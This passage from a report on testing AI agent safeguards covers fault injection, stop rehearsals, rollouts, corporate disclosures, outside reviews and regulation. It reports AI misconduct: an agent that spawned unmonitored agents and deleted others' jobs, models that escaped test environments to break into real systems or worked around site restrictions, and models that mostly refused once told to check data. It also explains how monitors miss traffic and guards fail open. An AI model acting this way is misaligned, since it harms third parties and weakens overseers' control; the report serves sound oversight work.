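Neither method shows what happens when the classifier times out or the approval service becomes unavailable. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that some faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Engineers therefore cause them deliberately. Netflix made this an established practice with its Simian Army, a set of tools that injected failures into its production systems to check that the service could withstand them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the same idea, known as chaos engineering, to evaluating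 agents.

The most detailed recent experiment is by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They placed a program between agents and their tools. The program could slightly alter a result, replace it with a wrong one, return the wrong type of data, report an error, delay the reply or never reply. To choose a realistic mixture of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions from the public repositories of 1,774 tool servers. They then ran 25 tasks with two sizes of model and three kinds of agent software, with and without faults, for 1,350 runs in total.

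Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, as judged by another model. Most runs still finished, so a team that monitored only crashes would have missed most of the damage. The larger model handled the faults no better than the smaller one. The researchers regard the mix of faults as a stress test because 91% of them were permanent and people are more likely to report problems that persist.

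Some tests of AI agents use a program that makes the tools fail but leaves the guardrails alone. A team could put the same kind of program between the harness and its classifier to delay, garble or drop verdicts, then check whether any action ran without a valid one. *AgentCheck* (2026) is a workbench with 12 types of fault and 120 example scenarios. In one of its tests, which also suits failed approvals, a tool answers "permission denied", and the agent passes only if it reports this and doesn't try a workaround.

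A team shouldn't expect the agent to notice a broken check. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), tools returned faulty data without an error, and three leading models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of those runs. Telling the models to check the data reduced wrong answers to 4.5%. But it also cut their accuracy on runs without faults from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. Anyone who repairs a guardrail after fault injection should also test it without faults to check that ordinary work still succeeds.

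Fault injection finds only the kinds of failure that the team thinks to cause. It can also be dangerous in a live system, because if the harness fails open, every injected timeout lets a real action run unchecked. A team should start in a copy of the system, then move to a few staff sessions in which every action can be undone.

Injected faults also have to be much rarer than in laboratory experiments. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes experiments that inject faults into up to half of the eligible steps. Even at 10%, a task with ten such steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault. At one fault in 10,000 calls, a service with a million calls a day would still have 100 cases a day to examine. The switch that turns injection on should expire automatically, in case someone forgets to turn it off and leaves the guardrail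 broken.

### Rehearsing the stop

Stop controls need practice too, and a useful rehearsal varies what is stopped. Cloudflare had a standard procedure for its killswitch before its outage in December 2025, and its engineers followed it. Rehearsing the usual case would not have revealed the bug, because it affected only one kind of rule.

To test whether an agent stops, a team could press stop while it is running a long command, while it is waiting for approval, and after it has started other agents. The team should then check that every process has ended and that no scheduled task restarts the work. An incident at Anthropic, described by thezvi, shows why the test should cover the other agents. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents, which ran without monitoring or permission prompts. The company noticed and shut the agent down after it had deleted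 other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

Rehearsals reveal controls that don't work, people who lack the access they need, and stops that take too long. A rehearsal with one agent under light load may not show what would happen with thousands of agents on an overloaded system. Rehearsals can also destroy unfinished work, so a team should begin with test accounts and its own staff.

### Releasing changes gradually

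A gradual rollout sends a change to a small share of users first, which limits the damage if it breaks something. Cloudflare was rolling out the larger request size this way on the day of its outage. But the engineers turned off the testing tool through a different system, which sent the change to every server within seconds. Automated alerts led them to declare an incident three minutes after the change. In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished work to make configuration changes safer.

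Limited release can also expose problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during use by employees in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added evaluations and monitoring, and restored access for a limited group.

A rollout is much less likely to reveal a guardrail that has stopped working. If a team with 10,000 actions a day sends 1% of its traffic to a new version, that version handles 100 actions a day. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, it should deny about one action every two weeks, so a first week without denials doesn't show whether the guardrail works. To find out, the team has to send its own test requests to the new version at every stage of the rollout.

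A slow rollout also delays repairs. If a fix for a broken guardrail takes a week to reach everyone, most users spend part of that week without protection. A team therefore needs a faster way to release emergency fixes, and it should rehearse the process before an emergency.

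## What do AI companies disclose about this testing, and what do rules require?

Anyone can run an open-source agent's tests, but only the company that makes a closed agent can run the tests for it, so outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, what it shows reviewers, and what laws or agreements require it to check. Companies publish a good deal about how their models behave, but much less about the software around the models.

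### How many agents come with safety results?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys public information about the technical and safety features of 30 deployed agents, including chat agents, browser agents and platforms for businesses. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and the gaps are concentrated in two categories, one of which is safety. The table gives the main results from the index's website.

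| What the developer has made public | Agents |
|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| Results of third-party safety testing | 7 of 30 |
| Results of the developer's own safety testing | 5 of 30 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| Safety evaluations of the agent, among the most autonomous agents | 4 of 13 |

A system card describes a release's abilities, risks and test results. The four agents in the last row are OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These three companies disclose more than most of the industry, though they also get most of the criticism in this section.

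A developer that publishes nothing may still test thoroughly, but the pattern suggests that many developers treat the model's safety as if it were the agent's. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, one of the index's researchers complains that many developers focus on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the agents built on top. A customer reading these developers' documents would learn how often the model refuses a dangerous request, but not whether the harness stops the action when the model agrees to it.

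The index describes agents as they were in 2025, and some developers may have published more since.

### What the published figures measure

The most detailed recent document is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assesses how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. The 186-page August edition has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors agents inside the company, with sections on evaluations of the monitors, on sandboxes and blocking classifiers, and on the limitations of these measures.

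Documents of this kind contain several sorts of figures, some of which describe the model. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's digest of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives a destructive-behaviour rate of 18% to 25% in one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. In these tests, someone had already written the beginning of the model's response, which makes bad behaviour more likely than in normal use.

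According to the same digest, Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That figure depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a monitor stopped receiving half of the responses, it would find about half as many problems, and the model would look safer.

Companies also publish how accurate their classifiers are, as Anthropic did for auto mode. They occasionally disclose that a safeguard was off. Anthropic's August report revealed that its biology classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then revised its rating for that category of risk.

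None of these figures measures how much of the safety code the companies' tests run or how many inserted faults those tests would catch. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions doesn't either, because it counts the reviewing model's decisions.

The refusal rate is probably the easiest of these figures to misread. Suppose a company sends its agent 1,000 forbidden requests. The model refuses 990 and attempts the other ten, and the harness's guard stops nine of those, so one forbidden action runs. If someone then breaks the guard while editing the harness, all ten run. The company can still truthfully publish a refusal rate of 99%, because the model still refuses 990 requests.

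A combined figure for the whole system would help only a little. It would fall from 99.9% to 99.0%, which many readers would take for a small change even though forbidden actions had risen tenfold. The broken guard would be obvious only if the company reported the guard's own record, which fell from nine out of ten to none.

### What outside reviewers can see

Some companies let outside reviewers see more than the public can. The best-known reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and the risks they pose. Its access has ranged from a single document to a company's source code.

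In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

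The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Any published safety document can give too good an impression because of what it leaves out, even if every statement in it is accurate.

The review doesn't show whether the weakness was in the monitors' judgement, the code that runs them, or the traffic they received. A reviewer would need to see the code or run tests on it to find out which. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews of Anthropic to have different terms because the company has announced broader access for independent evaluators.

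Reviewers of OpenAI's agent monitoring had much deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could read OpenAI's codebase, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate what share of agent activity OpenAI monitored, which Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic.

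The range is wide, given that the reviewers could read the code. It also describes how much traffic is monitored, whereas testers measure how much of the code their tests run. A company that monitors 94% of its traffic could have tested its monitoring code far less than one that monitors 75%. The estimate applies to the system as it was on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it.

The exercise found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI has told METR that it fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this. The full findings are in a 61-page report that went to OpenAI's staff, so the public can read only a summary.

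Even a review of documents can find mistakes. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The error was small, but it resembles the way the audit described earlier left missing checks out of its pass rate. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

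The same distinction matters for safety code. A reviewer may conclude that an agent is safe enough because its model isn't capable of much harm, but that isn't evidence of whether its guards work. As models become more capable, this reason for calling an agent safe weakens, and safety depends more on the guards.

### Problems that Anthropic found late

A company's search for incidents can miss some, so a clean result doesn't prove that none occurred. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's session) for cases in which a model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into real systems. It found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff identified the missing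 set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Preparing for an outside review therefore exposed the gap before the reviewers had given an opinion. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a model examined those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

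In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also explains why its monitoring hadn't caught the incidents. It admits that its work on monitoring agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, to keep models off the internet.

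Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the harness blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This adds a second layer of protection, but also new safety code with at least three steps to test. If the alert failed, for example, the task would end without anyone learning why.

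In October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on less serious cases in which models had taken actions they shouldn't have on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

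Removing web access is cruder than improving a guardrail, but it is much easier to check. A rule about which forms an agent may submit, by contrast, needs a test for every kind of form. However, evaluations without web access are less like real use.

These disclosures are unusually frank. They also mean that Anthropic looks worse in public than a company that never searched its transcripts.

### Why companies withhold detail

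Companies give two main reasons for withholding information. The first is competition. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. In the report, Anthropic says it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

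The second reason is security. In its October report on unintended actions, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations whose websites were involved and some details of each case, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The organisations had also asked not to be named.

Both reasons are sound in some cases. A monitor's exact instructions would help an attacker evade it, and describing an unrepaired hole invites attacks. The amount that companies withhold varies a lot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

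METR responds to redactions by describing them. Its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions depend on trust.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so it is too early to hire people to verify them. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and the public could tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones.

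Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. Her own team published its methods for one investigation but not its prompts or code.

Test results for safety code seem easier to publish than most of this material. If a company reported that its tests cover 180 of 200 safety branches and catch 45 of 50 inserted faults, competitors would learn almost nothing they could copy, and attackers wouldn't learn which 20 branches are untested. The company might still worry that journalists would treat 90% as a scandal while a rival that published nothing escaped notice. Requiring all companies to publish these results would remove that disadvantage.

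The US government is unlikely to publish what companies don't disclose. The administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that assesses models, to stop publishing reports of its assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit duty to test. Articles 9 and 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, act to reduce them, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans.

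The provider must also keep dated and signed test reports in its technical documentation. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. Neither article sets a level of code coverage or specifies whether a broken check should allow or block the agent's action. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both articles, because the Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. An agent that deletes files on a company's servers isn't high-risk merely because it could do expensive damage.

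Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess whether their protections work. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model of this kind. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

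SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most failures of an agent's approval gate would cause far less harm than that. The law also leaves the choice of tests to the company.

The newest commitments are in the White House accord of September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

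In December, the companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have the board committee hold a first compliance review by then. The auditors have no set date to finish.

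The accord comes closer than SB 53 to asking for tests of safeguards, because an auditor can hardly assess whether a control works without testing it or examining someone else's tests. But an auditor could still write a favourable report after only reading a policy document and interviewing two managers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is valid.

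| Rule | Does it ask for tests of safeguards? | Does it ask for evidence of them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, in general terms, for high-risk systems | Yes, in files that authorities can inspect |
| California's SB 53 | It leaves the tests to the company | Yes, as public summaries about catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Yes, through an outside assessment, but with no set method | Yes, for a committee of the board |

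Private certification is more specific about timing. Desai describes a new scheme that combines an established security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. That is better than a single audit, but quarterly tests alone would be far too rare for a guardrail. The proof-testing calculation given earlier shows that a guardrail with one hidden failure a year would not be working about 12% of the time, even if every test were perfect. The company would still need its own daily tests, and an auditor could usefully check that it runs them.

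Some of the most concrete demands come from a company, Anthropic, rather than a government. Anthropic asks the outside testers of its unreleased models to verify isolation, have a model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, and then have it try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. This tests a specific safeguard before it is needed and gives a clear result. The request applies only to a small group of partners, and Anthropic introduced it after models had reached real systems.

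### How aviation sets the level of testing

Aviation regulators have long dealt with software whose failure can kill people. The usual standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, and requires more coverage where that effect is more severe.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage that the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every statement, every decision outcome, and MC/DC |
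| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every decision outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None specified |
| E | No effect on safety | None specified |

How often the software runs doesn't affect its level. A protection that most pilots never see in use may need the strictest coverage, while an entertainment system that runs for the whole flight may need none. Developers of AI agents could grade their code the same way. The branch that decides whether an agent may wipe a database would need the most thorough testing, even if it rarely runs, and the code that formats the agent's answers would need the least.

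DO-178C also limits the cheating described earlier. Engineers have to derive tests from written requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests reach. If the tests miss some code, the engineers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code shouldn't be there. A test that runs a line without checking anything wouldn't count, because it doesn't verify a requirement.

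The comparison has limits. Aircraft software changes slowly, but a team may update its agent's harness every day, so it would have to automate nearly all of this work. A language model has no decisions of the kind MC/DC measures, so the standard could cover only the code around it. An agent's developers often can't list everything it may do, so the worst effect of a failure is harder to judge than for a fuel gauge.

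The EU's AI Act also sets stricter requirements where the risk is greater, but it classifies the risk of whole systems by their use. It doesn't require more thorough testing for the code that stops a dangerous action than for the code that draws the screen.
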